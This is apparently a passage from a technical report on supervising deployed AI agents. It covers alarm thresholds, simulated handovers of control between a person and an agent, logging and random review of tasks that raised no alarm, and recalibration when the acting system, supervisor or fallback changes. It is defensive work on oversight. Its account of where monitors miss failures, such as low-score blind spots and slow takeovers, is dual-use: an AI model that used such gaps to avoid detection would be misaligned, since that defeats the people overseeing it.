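The evidence is preliminary. Yan and colleagues chose the larger test set for the programming sessions after exploring the data, and with an earlier test set of 26 sessions the gain could have been due to chance. Only eight of the 78 sessions had more than one error. Unmeasured differences in difficulty could also make failures cluster, even if no failure causes another. A supervisor can use the pattern to predict failures either way, but correcting an error will prevent later ones only if that error helps cause them.

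In the worked example, suppose a failed step raised the base rate for the next few steps from 10% to 30%. With *c*/*V* at 0.05, the best threshold would drop from 0.85 to 0.18 until the risk subsided.

### When to take control and when to give it back

Yan and colleagues also modelled how a person and an AI agent could share a long project. In one mode, the agent works alone. In the other, a person directs the work with AI help and decides how much effort to spend checking it. The researchers assume that checking makes one incident less likely to lead to another. They weigh progress against human work, checking, unstable results and each handover.

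A learning program chose how urgently to switch between modes, using a record of past incidents that gave older ones less weight. In a sample run, incidents made a takeover more likely, while a period without them led the person to check less and made a return of control to the agent more likely. The handover penalty discouraged rapid switching, as LazyDAgger's two thresholds did.

All the results on control come from simulation. When the agent started in charge, the learned policy scored −93.6 (higher is better), compared with −98.1 if the agent always stayed in charge. When the person started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person always stayed in charge. Without the fading memory, the policy's scores fell to −95.0 and −97.2, so when the person started in charge, switching was worse than leaving them in charge.

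The best division of work depended heavily on the assumptions. When the project began with the agent in charge, the person was in control 0.9% of the time if incidents had half the standard effect on later incidents, and 73.6% of the time if they had 1.5 times the standard effect. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's time in control from 76.0% to 13.7%.

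The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. It controls the rate of switching, not the exact moment, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop. Even at the highest rate allowed, a takeover takes a quarter of a time unit on average in a project that lasts eight units.

### A procedure for monitoring after deployment

1. **Log every check, including those that raise no alarm.** Record the alarm score, the threshold, the decision, the type of task and the versions of the acting system, supervisor and fallback. Add what the fallback did, how long it took, and the final outcome once it is known.
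2. **Watch for early signs of change.** Useful signs include shifts in the intervention rate, the distribution of scores and the mix of tasks. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also track changes in a model's internal representation of its inputs, its uncertainty and its calibration.
3. **Review a random sample of tasks that raised no alarm.** Give every task some chance of selection and record that chance.
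4. **Calculate an upper limit on the current failure rate.** If it exceeds what the operator can accept, hand work to the fallback while investigating, and return to an earlier version or retrain if necessary.
5. **Recalibrate after any change that could alter the scores, the base rate or the effect of an intervention.**

Lamaakal and colleagues tested a version of steps 2 to 4 on two image collections and an artificial data stream, with delayed labels and simulated costs. Their method, in which uncertainty alone can trigger the fallback, kept violations of the error limit close to zero at moderate cost. If a reviewer finds no failures in 100 sampled tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 3%. An operator with a 1% limit needs about 300 tasks without a failure before treating the system as safe. If the operator repeats the check every month for a year, each check needs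 about 550 to keep the total risk of a false reassurance at 5%.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. In the worked example with a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 2.05, about 14% of the tasks that raise no alarm have scores above 1, and these tasks contain 69% of the misses. Checking 20% of them and 2% of the others takes about 450 reviews per 10,000 tasks and finds seven or eight misses on average, while checking 450 tasks chosen uniformly at random finds two or three. To estimate the total number of misses, the operator counts each miss found in the higher-scoring group as 5 and each in the lower-scoring group as 50. The lower-scoring group still needs some reviews because a new kind of failure may not raise the score.

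The type of change determines how much the operator has to redo.

| Change | What it may alter | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New acting system | Base rate and the scores of the remaining failures | Test with the supervisor only observing, then redraw the frontier |
| New supervisor | What each score means | Recalibrate the score and threshold |
| New or busier fallback | Rescue rate, harm rate and cost of an intervention | Measure them again and recalculate the threshold |
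| New types of task or new rules | Any of the above | Calibrate on new examples, separately if there are enough |

Even a small change can affect how well a threshold works. CURA's false-alarm rate tripled with a different planner, and Safety Sentry asked more needless questions on an unfamiliar email service. If the acting system learns from its own work, each update also changes the situations it meets next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that standard guarantees for a fixed threshold do not directly apply in that case.

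If tests show that only the base rate has changed, the operator can correct the probabilities without refitting them. A fall from 10% to 1% divides the odds of failure by 11 at every score, which raises the threshold by 1.2 in the worked example. This correction needs a large sample, because at an average of 25 interventions per 1,000 tasks, chance alone can easily produce 16 in one batch and 34 in the next.
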